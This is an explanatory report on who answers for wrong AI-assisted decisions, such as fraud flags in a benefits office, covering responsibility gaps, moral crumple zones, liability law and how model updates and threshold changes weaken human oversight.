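| Knowledge | How the system reaches its results, and how often it is wrong | Its logic, outputs, limits and risks | Its abilities and limits, and automation bias | How to interpret and use the output |
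| Time | Enough for the type of decision, with no fixed minimum | Review before the decision takes effect | No minimum, but the organisation must provide support | Not mentioned |
| Authority | Power to overrule without fear of punishment | Discretion and authority to alter the decision | Power to disregard, override or reverse the output | Authority to make or change the decision |
| Independence | Room to consider facts the system lacks | Active review, not a token gesture | Two separate checks for some biometric systems | Analysis of the output and other relevant information |
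| Evidence | Override rates, planted errors and complaints | A record of how the human was involved | Logs kept for at least six months | Not part of the definition |

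## Who answers for a wrong decision when the task was shared with a machine?

Written tests for reviewers cover what a person needs before making a decision, but not who answers for a wrong one. Suppose the AI flags the claim for a mismatch between income and payroll records, and the caseworker refers it to investigators without phoning the employer. The claimant goes six weeks without money before the investigators find that the employer entered one month's wages twice.

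"Who was responsible?" can mean at least four things here:

- Role responsibility, the assigned duty, is the caseworker's.
- Causal responsibility lies with everyone who contributed to the outcome: the employer, the AI's supplier, the office manager and the caseworker.
- Legal responsibility, or liability, is an obligation that a court can enforce, such as paying compensation. Employers are often liable for their employees' mistakes at work, so the office may have to pay for the caseworker's error.
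- Moral responsibility makes it fair to blame someone. It depends on what the person knew and could have done.

The caseworker's signature is good evidence of role responsibility, but it doesn't show that the caseworker deserves the blame. Much of the argument about AI and responsibility comes from confusing different meanings of the word. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) points out that even the phrase "responsibility gap" covers several meanings, from blame to accountability to the public.

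### The argument for a responsibility gap

The phrase comes from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, who argued that learning machines do harm for which nobody can fairly answer. The argument has five premises:

1. People are responsible only for what they control. They must know the relevant facts and be able to choose between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, someone has that control. The manual specifies what the machine will do, so an operator who follows it answers for the results. If the machine behaves differently, the manufacturer answers. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is responsible, unless the candle exploded.
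3. A learning machine changes its own rules as it works, so no manual can specify what it will do. Nobody can read off what a neural network has learned, and a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors.
4. People often cannot supervise such a machine, because it has more information than they do, works too fast or would cost too much to watch.
5. Society will not give these machines up, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

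So nobody has enough control over some of the machine's actions to answer for them. Matthias gives the example of a lift that learns a building's traffic patterns and then strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, at great cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since it was installed.

The fourth premise is the hardest to apply to decision support, where a person is already there to check. Matthias considers having an expert verify the output of a machine that diagnoses lung cancer, but rules it out because the machine is meant for places without one. The benefits office has caseworkers, and if they cannot check a flag, the reason is usually that someone gave them too little time or a screen that displays only a score. If the office made checking impossible, it can't use that as proof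 that nobody had control.

Matthias also dismisses statistical knowledge too quickly. He writes that knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance doesn't help to assign responsibility, because it is no guarantee against errors. But people routinely answer for risks they can only estimate. If 41% of the fraud system's flags are right, a manager can foresee about 12 wrong flags a day without knowing which claimants they will affect.

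### Replies to Matthias

One reply is that somebody always chose to use the machine. Matthias anticipates this in a footnote, where he accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling risky lifts without adequate warnings, but treats this as separate from responsibility for what a particular lift did. The distinction is sound, but it leaves a much smaller gap in responsibility than he suggests, limited to harm of a kind that nobody could reasonably have expected. The manager who introduced the fraud software could not have foreseen this employer's mistake, but could have foreseen that payroll records contain mistakes and that some honest claimants would suffer for them.

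Another reply is that an institution can accept responsibility in advance. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) uses the term "deflationists" for people who think existing institutions can absorb the remaining uncertainty. Before it switches the software on, the benefits office could promise to explain every wrongful referral and repay the claimant, whoever was at fault. Matthias himself notes that taxes and insurance already spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault.

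Whether such a promise closes the gap depends on what responsibility is for. *Responsibility gaps and technology* traces much of the dispute to an older one about the importance of "reactive attitudes", such as resentment and gratitude. An office can take on responsibility if that means owing people an explanation and a remedy, but if it means being a fair target of resentment, a promise to pay leaves the claimant with nobody to resent. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, asks what the problem with a gap would be. One answer is that people take less care when they expect no blame. A promise of compensation can restore some of the pressure to be careful, but only if the payments are large enough for managers to notice.

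Another reply is that large organisations had such gaps long before AI. Business ethicists call this the problem of "many hands", which *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes as a bad outcome at a company for which no individual is clearly responsible. In an example without AI from *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025), a president must authorise a nuclear strike and two officers must then turn their keys. If the president does not authorise the strike, nobody is responsible for the fact that it didn't happen, on the principle that people are responsible only for what they could have changed. The president could not have launched the missiles without the officers, and the officers never had a choice to make. The gap comes partly from this strict definition of responsibility, since most people would say the president decided the matter.

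The comparison shows that AI did not create the problem, but that is no excuse for leaving it unsolved. An office can at least ask a human colleague why they suspected a claimant, but it may be unable to get an explanation from the software. *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* argues that technology creates no gap at all, because moral responsibility is a flexible process. Matthias has since put more weight on power. He told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and the rich "who can afford ...". This differs from his 2004 diagnosis, because a company that escapes responsibility through its power may have had plenty of control.

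### The moral crumple zone

Sometimes one person takes too much of the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares that person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, and this protects the technology.

One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447 from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The computers on the Airbus A330 normally prevented pilots from causing a stall, in which the wings meet the air too steeply and lose lift. During the flight, ice blocked the tubes that measured the plane's speed. Without reliable readings, the autopilot could not work, and the plane switched to a mode with no stall protection. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up, and the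 plane stalled.

The pilots needed to push the nose down, but the cockpit's design made this harder to work out. Neither pilot could feel what the other was doing with the controls, and at one point one was pushing forward while the other pulled back. When the angle became extreme, the computer treated the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Each time a pilot lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning returned, so the right action set off the alarm. The plane hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze.

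French investigators cited training and the aircraft's feedback to the crew as well as the pilots' responses, but Elish found that American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Airbus already knew that the tubes could ice up and had begun replacing them, but had not yet replaced the ones on this plane. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft, so they had little practice flying by hand. American rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft. They also count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the pilot then fails, only the pilot officially counts as having failed.

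The pilots did make the fatal mistake, and Elish does not deny it, but she claims that their share of the blame exceeded their share of the control. She offers no way to measure either. She also describes a case in which the operators escaped blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses. Its operators could not see the malfunction, and by the time the public heard of it, months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish concludes that moral crumple zones tend to form straight after a highly publicised accident, which is a reason for organisations to investigate before naming a culprit.

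In May 2026 the Paris appeal court took a very different view of flight 447 and convicted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter. AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026) reports that the court called them "solely and entirely responsible". The president of the victims' association said that the dead pilots had been "rehabilitated", according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026). The conviction is not final, as Airbus announced an appeal to France's highest court in *AF447 Flight* (2026) and Air France said it would appeal too. The court's word "solely" also goes further than Elish, who thinks that many people, including the pilots, shared control.

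### Blame for obeying and blame for checking

Operators are in a double bind when every choice brings blame. This can happen when they are responsible for an outcome but lack the authority, information or time to control it. The operator at the Israeli cheese factory, whose calculated share of the decision was zero, is a small example. Douer and colleagues described three incidents to five people at the factory. Each incident started with an alert that a milk container was empty and needed flushing. The researchers then asked how responsible the operator was for the loss.

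| What the operator did | Loss in shekels | How responsible the five thought the operator was |
|---|---|---|
| Obeyed a false alert and ruined a full container | 10,000 | Supervisor, finance chief, quality manager and production worker: fully. Operator: slightly |
| Obeyed a false alert and ruined a partly full container | 2,000 | Production worker: fully. Supervisor, finance chief and quality manager: partly. Operator: slightly |
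| Doubted a true alert and went to check | 750 | Supervisor, finance chief and production worker: responsible for the delay. Quality manager and operator: slightly |

Three of the five managers held the operator responsible both for trusting an alert and for doubting one. Douer and colleagues describe these answers as anecdotal, and five people are too few to show how common the attitude is. The managers were also judging something different from what the model calculated, which was how much the operator's judgement should change the outcome, given a choice between flushing the container and going to look. The supervisor pointed to a third option, calling the colleague who had filled it. A call would have taken far less time than a 15-minute inspection, so the managers may have been right that the operator neglected a duty, even though the calculated share was zero.

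The caseworker is in a similar position if they must either phone the employer and miss the daily quota or skip the call and answer for the wrongful referral. Being able to hold the claim removes this dilemma only if the office does not count the delay against them.

An AI that catches a person's mistakes may not relieve that person of blame either. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows under Epistemic Dependence* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people played students planning their courses with a human adviser. In some versions, the adviser overlooked an invalid course. The adviser then found the mistake in a rule book or by asking an AI to check, or an AI monitoring the conversation flagged it. Every participant ended up with a valid timetable.

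Trust in the adviser still fell when they made a mistake. On a scale from 1 to 100, average trust in an adviser who worked without AI was 85 with no mistake and 64 with one. For an adviser who asked the AI to check, it was 83 and 67. The type of AI involvement did not significantly change the size of the fall. Trust in the AI did not rise significantly when it caught the mistake, and ratings of the adviser and AI as a team fell on some measures.

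Kim and colleagues' experiment suggests that clients who see software correct a professional will not treat the result as a shared success. It does not show that people blame humans for a machine's errors, because the mistakes were the adviser's own and the AI was always right, so losing trust in the adviser was reasonable. The researchers also inferred responsibility from trust and did not ask about it directly.

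### Judging a single decision

For an investigator looking into one wrongful referral, Douer and Meyer proposed two measures in 2023 to replace the average human share. The first is the person's contribution to the information behind the decision:

Contribution = D(all, AI) / (D(all, AI) + D(all, own))

Here "all" is the probability of fraud that a rational person would reach from all the evidence, "AI" is the probability from the AI's output alone, and "own" is the probability from the person's own evidence alone. D is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

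Their worked example can be applied to a benefits office. Suppose 20% of claims are fraudulent, and the AI flags 69% of fraudulent claims and 7% of honest ones. A flag alone makes fraud about 72% likely. From the file alone, the caseworker would put the chance of fraud at 1%. Combining the flag and the file gives 8%. On their distance measure, this combined estimate is 0.58 from the AI's and 0.16 from the caseworker's, so the caseworker contributed almost 80% of the information.

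The second measure is how reasonable the action was:

Reasonableness = e^(expected value of the chosen action − expected value of the best action)

The best action always scores 1, or 100%, and worse ones score less. Suppose a correct decision gains 10 points, a wrongful referral loses 10 and a missed fraud loses 20. Paying the claim has an expected value of 0.08 × (−20) + 0.92 × 10, or 7.6, compared with −8.4 for referring it. Paying is therefore 100% reasonable and referring close to 0%. If the claim later proves fraudulent, the office has lost 20 points through bad luck, and the caseworker is not to blame.

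Separating bad luck from bad judgement is valuable because people who know how a case ended find it hard to ignore the outcome. The percentages deserve less trust. An action one unit worse than the best scores 37%, so a choice that is £1 worse scores 37% if the office counts in pounds, but practically zero if it counts in pence. The contribution figure also describes how an ideal reasoner would have used the evidence, so a caseworker who read the file and then tossed a coin would get the same 80%.

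Both measures also take the person's information as given. A caseworker who sees only the flag has a contribution of 0%, and referring the claim scores as 100% reasonable because fraud is 72% likely. The scores are the same whether the office hid the file or the caseworker didn't bother to open it. To tell these cases apart, an investigator has to ask whose duty it was to check the file and who made it possible to do so.

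### Duties along the chain

The caseworker decides what to do about a claim, but other people decide what the caseworker can see and how much time there is to decide. One way to divide the duties is by Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' principle that responsibility should not exceed authority, and authority should not exceed ability. The table applies this principle to the fraud software.

| Who | What they can know or change | Duty | What they answer for |
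|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data, tests and what the screen displays | Test the model on different kinds of claimant and disclose where it fails | Faults that proper tests would have revealed |
| Buyer | Whether to use the software, and on what terms | Check that it suits the office's claims and secure access to its records | Use of a tool that nobody tested for this purpose |
| Manager | Cut-off, quotas and time per claim | Leave enough time for checks and let caseworkers hold a claim | Errors that a check would have caught, had there been time |
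| Caseworker | The facts of this claim | Read the file, look for missing facts and report recurring errors | Evidence that they ignored or could easily have obtained |
| Auditor | Patterns across thousands of claims | Investigate samples of flagged and unflagged claims and report the results | Patterns that they missed through carelessness or concealed |

Responsibility for the six weeks without money depends on small differences in the facts. If the quota left no time to phone the employer, the manager is most responsible. If the caseworker had an hour to spare and didn't call, the caseworker is most responsible. If the developer knew that duplicate payroll entries often caused false flags and told nobody, the developer bears much of the responsibility. And if the caseworker saw the duplicate entry and referred the claim anyway, the quota is no excuse, because paying the claim would have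 taken no longer than referring it.

Read literally, however, the principle would let people avoid responsibility by staying ignorant. A manager who never asks for the software's error rate lacks the ability to set a sensible cut-off, and so would seem not to be responsible for a bad one. Ability therefore has to include what a person could reasonably have found out, as the tracing condition already allows.

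The auditor is a harder case, because auditors can find a fault that they have no power to correct. They can answer only for finding and reporting it, so the principle works only if somebody else has a duty to respond. An office could also satisfy the principle by taking away both the caseworker's authority and their responsibility. That would be fair to the caseworker, but no one would then look for the duplicate entry. Matching responsibility to authority protects staff from unfair blame, but to protect claimants, the office must also give someone enough of both to find and correct such errors.

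Sometimes the office pays a fraudulent claim or refers an honest one even though everyone did their duty. Nobody deserves blame in that case, but the office can still owe an honest claimant the money it did not pay.

### Where liability law stands

A claimant cannot sue the software, because an AI system has no legal personality. Under ordinary negligence law, the claimant has to show that a person or organisation breached a duty and that the breach caused the harm. The usual standard of proof in civil cases, as Douer and Meyer explain, is "more likely than not". Traditionally, the claimant receives full damages if the proven probability is above 50% and nothing otherwise.

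This all-or-nothing rule works badly when many people contributed. Suppose one person was at fault for the harm, with a 40% chance that it was the developer, 35% that it was the manager and 25% that it was the caseworker. The claimant was certainly wronged but could not prove a case against any of them. Some legal systems soften the rule with comparative responsibility, which divides the damages in proportion to each party's contribution.

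Causation was also the main obstacle in the criminal case over flight 447. A lower court acquitted Airbus and Air France in 2023, accepting that they had made errors of "imprudence" but finding "no indisputable link of causality" with the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). The families won a conviction after 17 years. The maximum fine was €225,000 for each company, which Insurance Journal equates to a few minutes of revenue.

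Under product liability, victims do not have to prove carelessness, but they must still prove that the product was defective and caused the damage. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive expressly counts software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss, so it would not normally help someone whose benefits stopped. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability that would have made fault easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

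The claimant would probably do better to pursue the benefits office itself, by appealing against the decision or, if the office broke data protection law, by seeking compensation under the GDPR. In either case, the claimant would not have to prove whether the caseworker or the software made the mistake.

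## What happens to control when the AI's policy changes?

People can fairly be held responsible for a decision only if they could have known what the AI was likely to get wrong, and a change in its policy can make that knowledge out of date. For example, a caseworker may accept flags for shared bank accounts quickly because they have nearly always been right. If a policy change makes those flags less reliable, the caseworker may keep accepting them quickly and refer honest people.

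### How people learn an AI's mistakes

Operators seldom know how an AI works inside, but over many cases they notice where it fails. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) calls the conditions under which an AI makes mistakes its error boundary. An operator's understanding of that boundary is part of their mental model of the AI. Bansal and colleagues ran the founding experiment on what happens to teams when an update moves the boundary.

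Paid online workers played a game in which they labelled objects as defective or not, with advice from an AI called Marvin that was right 80% of the time. The correct labels were random, so players could not learn to judge the objects themselves. They could only learn which kinds of objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares. Accepting right advice earned four cents and accepting wrong advice cost 16. Players who distrusted Marvin's advice could press a button that always gave the right answer but earned nothing. A player who accepted all the advice would also earn nothing on average.

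Halfway through the 150 rounds, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. For one group, the update only removed errors, so Marvin might now fail on small blue squares instead of all blue squares. These players did better than they would have without an update. For another group, the update also introduced new errors, and these players did worse than people whose Marvin was not updated. Their results steadied only after they had relearned which cases Marvin got wrong.

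The payoffs help explain this. Over the last 75 rounds, a player who knew Marvin's errors perfectly would earn about $2.40 at 80% accuracy and $2.55 at 85%. Accepting a single new mistake cost 16 cents, more than the benefit of the update. An incompatible update would do less damage in work where mistakes have smaller consequences.

The game was also easier than most office work because players saw the result of every round immediately. If investigators take six weeks to settle a referral, a caseworker who gets 20 flags each working day will have handled about 600 flags from a new model before learning whether the first was right.

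People also tend to learn slowly from the results they do see. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used a simulated AI to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about pictures. Participants revised their beliefs about its accuracy in the right direction, but at about half the rate that Bayes' rule prescribes. They also carried beliefs from one task to the next, although the AI's accuracy differed between tasks. A belief ten points higher at the end of one task predicted a starting belief three to four points higher in the next.

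The experiment did not test an update, because accuracy within each task stayed fixed, but slow learning would make an update more harmful. Suppose flags about income used to be right 80% of the time and are now right 60% of the time. Someone who weighed each result perfectly would need about 29 results, on average, before the evidence favoured the lower figure by 20 to 1, while someone who gave each result half its proper weight would need about 57.

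*Rel-A.I* (2024), a paper on how people rely on language models, cites two studies in which people who started with an overconfident system kept relying on it wrongly after it became calibrated. An update that fixes a fault may therefore not change the habits people formed around that fault.

### The compatibility score

Bansal and colleagues measure how well an update preserves an AI's past successes with a compatibility score:

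C = (cases that both models get right) / (cases that the old model gets right)

A score of 1 means the update introduced no new errors, and a score of 0 means the new model gets every case wrong that the old model got right.

Suppose the old model in the benefits office is right about 800 of 1,000 claims. The operator has learned exactly which ones, accepts the AI's answers on those, and handles the other 200 alone with 90% accuracy. The new model is right about 850 claims, but only 720 of them are among the 800 the old model got right, so the compatibility score is 720/800, or 0.9.

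| | Old model | New model, before the operator relearns | New model, after the operator relearns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims the AI gets right | 800 | 850 | 850 |
| Claims on which the operator accepts the AI's answer | 800 | 800 | 850 |
| Correct decisions among these | 800 | 720 | 850 |
| Correct decisions among the claims the operator handles alone | 180 of 200 | 180 of 200 | 135 of 150 |
| Total correct decisions | 980 | 900 | 985 |

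The AI gets 50 more claims right, but the team gets 80 fewer right. Until the operator relearns when to trust the AI, only the new model's accuracy on the 800 trusted claims matters, not its overall accuracy. In this example, accuracy on those claims is the compatibility score. A model that is right about 850 claims could have a score anywhere from 0.81 to 1, so a supplier that announces only overall accuracy leaves out the figure that matters most in the first weeks.

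Relearning adds only five correct decisions per 1,000 claims. The office would need 16,000 more claims, or 160 working days at 100 claims a day, to make up for each 1,000 that the operator handled with outdated knowledge. The new model does save some work, since the operator eventually handles 150 claims alone instead of 200.

The example assumes an operator who knew the old model perfectly. An operator who accepts every recommendation would instead go from 800 correct decisions to 850 on the day of the update. Incompatible updates therefore do the most harm to people who had learned to use the AI well. Hatherley (2025) similarly argues in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, a philosophical paper on model updates, that the risk is greatest when users are already familiar with a system and confident about its performance.

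Training a model on more data can produce a low compatibility score. Bansal and colleagues trained models to predict reoffending, hospital deaths and unpaid loans, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The larger training set improved performance every time, but compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76, so in the worst case the better model failed on 60% of the cases its predecessor had got right. Few routine updates involve 25 times as much data, so these scores may be lower than an office should expect.

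An update can also raise an AI's average score while making its advice worse for one operator. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (Martinez, Gal and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical doctor who specialises in facial moles. An update raises an AI's accuracy on all moles from 70% to 90% but lowers it on facial moles to 60%. The doctor may notice the drop and start to distrust the AI in general, or may miss it and keep trusting the AI. Similarly, an update that improves advice for the rest of an office could make it worse for a caseworker who handles only seasonal workers.

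### Updates to language models

Organisations that have written and tested instructions for a language model face a similar problem. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) gave successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama the same instructions for grading how relevant a passage was to a search query, and compared the grades with human ones.

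Newer versions were not consistently better. On one dataset, moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini cut exact agreement with the human grades from 56% to 36% under one set of instructions, but raised it from 39% to 45% under another. An office could not have predicted from the model's general reputation whether agreement would rise or fall under its own instructions.

Even successful updates lost some correct answers. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite agreed with the human grades more often than version 3.1, but Yu and colleagues still found a regression rate of 5.7%, which counts grades that the older version got right and the newer one got wrong. Chance variation is unlikely to explain such changes, because repeated runs of the Gemini Flash models gave almost identical overall results. The researchers identified one cause, which was that some newer models interpreted the grading criteria too strictly.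 In signal detection terms, this is a change in the response criterion, or threshold, and an update can cause it without anyone intending it.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, use the term "negative flip" for a question that the old model answers correctly and the new model gets wrong. For example, when asked for the loudest animal on Earth, a Qwen2.5 model chose the blue whale, which the test counts as correct, but its Qwen3 successor chose the howler monkey. The compatibility score is the share of the old model's right answers that the new model also gets right.

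Sheng and Lu studied five updates to small open-weight models. On one set of 500 programming tasks, the old models solved between 121 and 296, and the new ones failed on 17 to 40 of those, which puts the compatibility scores somewhere between 0.67 and 0.94. They then looked for signs that could predict flips. The new model's confidence was the best guide for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, but measures that compared the two versions more often added useful information on harder mathematics and programming. No single sign worked best everywhere, so an operator who sees only a confidence figure cannot count on it to show which answers an update has made wrong.

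Both studies show that updates change which of an AI's answers are right, but neither included operators, so they don't measure how well people cope with those changes. Larger models may also switch between right and wrong answers less often than the small ones that Sheng and Lu tested.

### A change of threshold

Suppose a manager lowers the cut-off so that the AI flags 40 claims a day instead of 20. The caseworker still refers 95% of flagged claims and 5% of unflagged ones. For the table, suppose also that nine or ten claims in 100 are fraudulent and that the AI, at its old cut-off, flags 87% of fraudulent claims and 13% of honest ones.

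| | 20 flags a day | 40 flags a day |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged claims referred | 19 | 38 |
| Unflagged claims referred | 4 | 3 |
| Total claims referred | 23 | 41 |
| Human share of the decision | 37% | 29% |
| Share of flags that are right | 41% | 23% |
| Honest claimants referred | About 15 | About 32 |

The 18 extra referrals include about one more fraud and 17 more honest people. The caseworker has done nothing differently and still departs from the AI's advice on five claims a day. The manager changed the outcome for those 17 honest people, although the caseworker's name is on their referrals.

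The human share falls after someone lowers the threshold, when it should rise. Each flag is now weaker evidence, so a caseworker who knew about the change would reject more flags, much as the students in Douer and Meyer's second experiment relied less on a classifier with an unsuitable criterion. A falling share is therefore a sign that the operator has not adjusted to the new threshold.

The new threshold also leaves the caseworker less time to adjust. If the caseworker still spends ten minutes on each flagged claim, 40 flagged claims take 400 minutes of a 450-minute day, leaving 50 seconds for each of the other 60.

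### The responsibility cliff

That table gives the human share for two stable periods, before and after the change. In 2023, Saad and Meyer proposed a model for changing conditions. It uses causation strength, roughly how much one factor contributes to a result, to estimate the automation's influence on the operator and the operator's causal responsibility. They applied it to a yes-or-no classification that unfolds over time.

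In Saad and Meyer's results, automation needs high detection sensitivity to influence people significantly, but even excellent automation is unlikely to influence an operator who is also good at telling the cases apart. Its influence is large only with particular combinations of human and machine sensitivity, so fatigue or anything else that reduces the operator's sensitivity can sharply change their share of responsibility for the outcome. Saad and Meyer call this a "responsibility cliff".

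The earlier signal detection example shows how steep such a drop might be. The AI had a sensitivity of 2.3, and an operator who weighed its advice perfectly would reject a flag only if the evidence in the file favoured honesty by more than 6.7 to 1. An operator with a sensitivity of 2 would find evidence that strong in 52% of the honest claims that the AI had wrongly flagged. The figure falls to 30% at a sensitivity of 1.5 and to 8% at 1. The operator still reasons perfectly, but as the evidence becomes less clear, it is rarely strong enough to outweigh the flag. A caseworker who catches half of the AI's false alarms in the morning might catch very few by the end of a long day.

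Improving the AI can also reduce the share of its mistakes that an operator catches. If the operator's sensitivity stays at 1.5 and an update raises the AI's from 2.3 to 3, the share of false alarms that the operator should reject falls from 30% to about 16%. The updated AI raises fewer false alarms, so the team as a whole does better. But a manager can rely less on caseworkers to catch the AI's mistakes, even if they are as skilled and alert as before.

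The office can produce a similar shift by changing only how it describes the job. *Context-Based Human Influence and Causal Responsibility for Assisted Decision-Making* (Saad and Meyer, 2025) reports an experiment in which 400 participants tended to contribute less when they supervised automation that made the decisions than when the automation advised them. A benefits office that renamed its caseworkers "AI supervisors" might therefore get less scrutiny from them, even with the same software.

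### Announced, silent and gradual change

People explore again when they know they have a new system. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) examined the chat logs of 246 people who had moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The way they phrased their requests had settled by their last sessions with the old model, but with the new one it varied about as much as a typical beginner's. However, these people had chosen the new model, whereas a caseworker usually has to use whatever the office installs while keeping up with the queue.

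Operators who hear about an update learn that their knowledge of the AI may be out of date, but not which part of it. Suppose the operator in the 1,000-claim example hears about the update and, to be safe, handles every claim alone. At 90% accuracy they make 900 correct decisions, as many as if they had carried on as before, but do five times as much work by hand. Handling every claim alone improves accuracy only if the compatibility score is below the operator's own accuracy on the claims they used to leave to the AI, and few operators know either number.

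When a supplier replaces a model without notice, the only sign may be that similar cases get different answers. Hatherley describes a doctor who enters the same details for two patients, one before an update and one after it, and receives two different diagnoses. The doctor cannot assume that the later diagnosis is better, because an update can improve an AI overall and still make it worse on some cases. Even experts who inspect the system cannot say why the current version gives a different output from its predecessor for the same input, a problem Hatherley calls update opacity. Copies of one system can also start to behave differently if two hospitals update them separately, so a doctor who works at both may have to learn where each copy makes errors, even though both have the same name.

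Hatherley considers whether it is a double standard to worry more about changes in software than about human advisers, who also change their minds without explaining why. He replies that people can ask a human expert for reasons, that small updates can change an AI's behaviour dramatically, and that one AI may affect millions of decisions. The first point is weaker than it looks, since a busy caseworker may never ask and a colleague may not know the real reason. A simpler difference is that an office knows when a new person has replaced a colleague, but may not know when a new model has replaced an old one under the same name and on the same screen.

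When change is gradual, nothing looks different at any one moment. In Hatherley's example, media coverage of a celebrity's diagnosis with a rare disease prompts many more people to see a doctor about it, and a model trained on earlier patients becomes less effective even though nobody has modified it.

People may not notice such a decline even when they see their own results. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, participants received immediate feedback while their automation became more or less reliable from one block of trials to the next. Their performance followed the automation's reliability, but their trust in it did not. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* found no significant difference in trust between people whose automation was improving and those whose automation was getting worse. Both studies measured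 trust through ratings, and people may change how they use a system before they change how they rate it. Still, an office should not assume that its caseworkers would report a slow decline.

### Does anyone still understand the system?

The tracing condition for meaningful human control requires at least one person who understood, or could have understood, what the system can do. After an update, this requirement has to apply to the version that made the recommendation. A manager who tested the old model on the office's claims and accepted its error rate can answer for that model's flags, but not necessarily for the new model's. The supplier's engineers know how they changed the model, but they may never have tried it on this office's claims. If nobody has, each person in the chain may understand part of the system without anyone understanding enough to meet the condition.

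Update opacity does not break the chain by itself, because tracing does not require an explanation of every output. A manager who knows how often the new model is wrong on each kind of claim can answer for using it without knowing why one claim's score fell from 74 to 61. If the supplier hid the update, the supplier bears more of the responsibility, because the office had no fair chance to find out.

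Continued learning is harder to fit into this account because there is no finished version to test. A manager who knowingly lets the software retrain itself on caseworkers' rejections resembles someone who decides by tossing a coin and is still responsible for the result. But someone who tosses a coin knows both possible outcomes beforehand. The manager's acceptance of the risk means much less if they have no idea how far the system's policy could change in a month.

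### Does the outcome still depend on the right reasons?

Tracking, the other condition, can fail even if the caseworker's behavior doesn't change. Accepting bank-account flags quickly was a good response to fraud when the AI raised them mainly for claimants who were using one account to make false claims. If the new model also flags honest couples with a joint account, the caseworker will refer them just as quickly, and whether they are referred will no longer depend on whether they are honest.

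Tracking still holds for the claims that the caseworker investigates, because a phone call to an employer reveals the same facts whichever version of the software flagged the claim. In the 1,000-claim example, tracking fails for 80 claims on which the operator had good reason to trust the AI. The operator made an informed, deliberate choice to rely on the AI for those claims, unlike a caseworker who accepts everything, but that reliance now leads to the same kind of mistake.

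Refusing every update would not protect tracking either. If more honest claimants take irregular work, an unchanged model will mistakenly flag more of them, and retraining may be the best way to make it respond to fraud again. A policy change can therefore restore the link between the outcome and the right reasons while making the operator's knowledge of the AI's errors outdated.

### Do limits set beforehand still bind?

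Wood argued that people can control autonomous weapons through limits they set in advance, but excluded systems that keep learning in the field. In decision support, how well a limit still works after the AI's policy changes depends on what the limit refers to.

A rule that a score may prompt a check but never stop a payment restrains every version of the model equally, because the rule doesn't depend on anything inside the model. The same is true of a cap on daily referrals. A cap of 25 would have prevented the lower threshold from raising referrals from 23 to 41, at least until someone had looked into the cause.

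A cut-off of 70, by contrast, stays in force but selects different claims if the new model scores claims differently. When the claim that scored 74 on Friday scores 61 on Monday, the AI no longer flags it, even though the manager has not changed the cut-off. A caseworker's private rule to accept bank-account flags quickly is just as vulnerable to a model change, because it depends on how the model produces those flags.

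Limits based on a model's known weaknesses can remain in place after a new model no longer has those weaknesses. Suppose the manager excluded people with irregular work from scoring because the old model scored them inaccurately. The new model may score them accurately but make mistakes with people who have just returned from parental leave, whom no rule excludes. The old limit then prevents the AI from being used on claims where it could help and doesn't protect against its new mistakes.

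## How can control be kept as the AI is updated?

If an update can make an operator's knowledge and the limits a manager has set out of date, an organisation can make updates less disruptive, check them before release, or watch for changes afterwards.

### Training a model to keep its old successes

A model learns by minimising a loss, a number that grows as its answers get worse. Ordinary training ignores the previous version, so Bansal and colleagues add a penalty for new mistakes:

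Total loss = L + λ × D

- L is the new model's ordinary loss on a case;
- D, which they call dissonance, equals L if the old model got the case right and 0 if it got it wrong;
- λ (lambda) sets the weight of the penalty.

The penalty for the same error is therefore 1 + λ times as large on a case that the old model got right as on any other case, or twice as large if λ is 1.

The penalty can reduce accuracy because training then puts less weight on correcting old mistakes. Martinez and colleagues write the loss as (1 − λ) × L + λ × D, so when λ reaches 1, the model learns nothing from cases its predecessor got wrong. In Bansal and colleagues' tests, a moderate penalty improved compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but near-complete compatibility could reduce accuracy much more.

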